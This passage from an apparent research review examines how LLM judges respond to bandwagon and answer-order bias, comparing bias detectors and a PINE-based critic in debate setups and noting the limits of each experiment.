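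In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on the bandwagon items rose from 51.8% to 53.6% when the judge received only the detector's yes-or-no label, and to 59.0% when it received the full analysis. The judge therefore responded mainly to the detector's arguments rather than the label alone, but a persuasive argument can still be wrong. The best detector, with 14 billion parameters, classified 82.8% of verdicts correctly in a test where half of them were biased. On the bandwagon items, only 12.5% of verdicts were biased. If the detector errs equally often in both directions, it would flag about 10 biased verdicts and 15 unbiased ones in every 100. The judge would then be asked to reconsider those 15 verdicts even though the cue had not changed them.

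The 8-billion-parameter detector adds about 6.6 seconds and a quarter of a cent per item. Deleting the majority statement from the prompt would cost less. GPT-4-Turbo spotted such statements every time Ye and colleagues asked it to look for bias, so a checker could also remove the statement and have the judge start again without it. None of the trials described here tested that.

Ma and colleagues used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input, to build a critic that ignores the order of the answers. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83.1% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the researchers swapped the two answers, compared with 79.3% when judging alone and 64.8% after debating a copy of itself. Adding the PINE model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, and meta-judges that had to select a verdict did not favor the PINE model's.

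The experiment does not show that removing the bias caused the improvement in debates, because the critic was a different model from the others (Qwen1.5 with 32 billion parameters) and Ma and colleagues did not report results for the same model without PINE. They also tested PINE only for answer order. PINE would not stop the critic from following a majority statement, which the critic would read like any other text. The closest equivalent for the bandwagon effect would be a critic whose prompt omits the statement, but every agent in their bandwagon test saw it.
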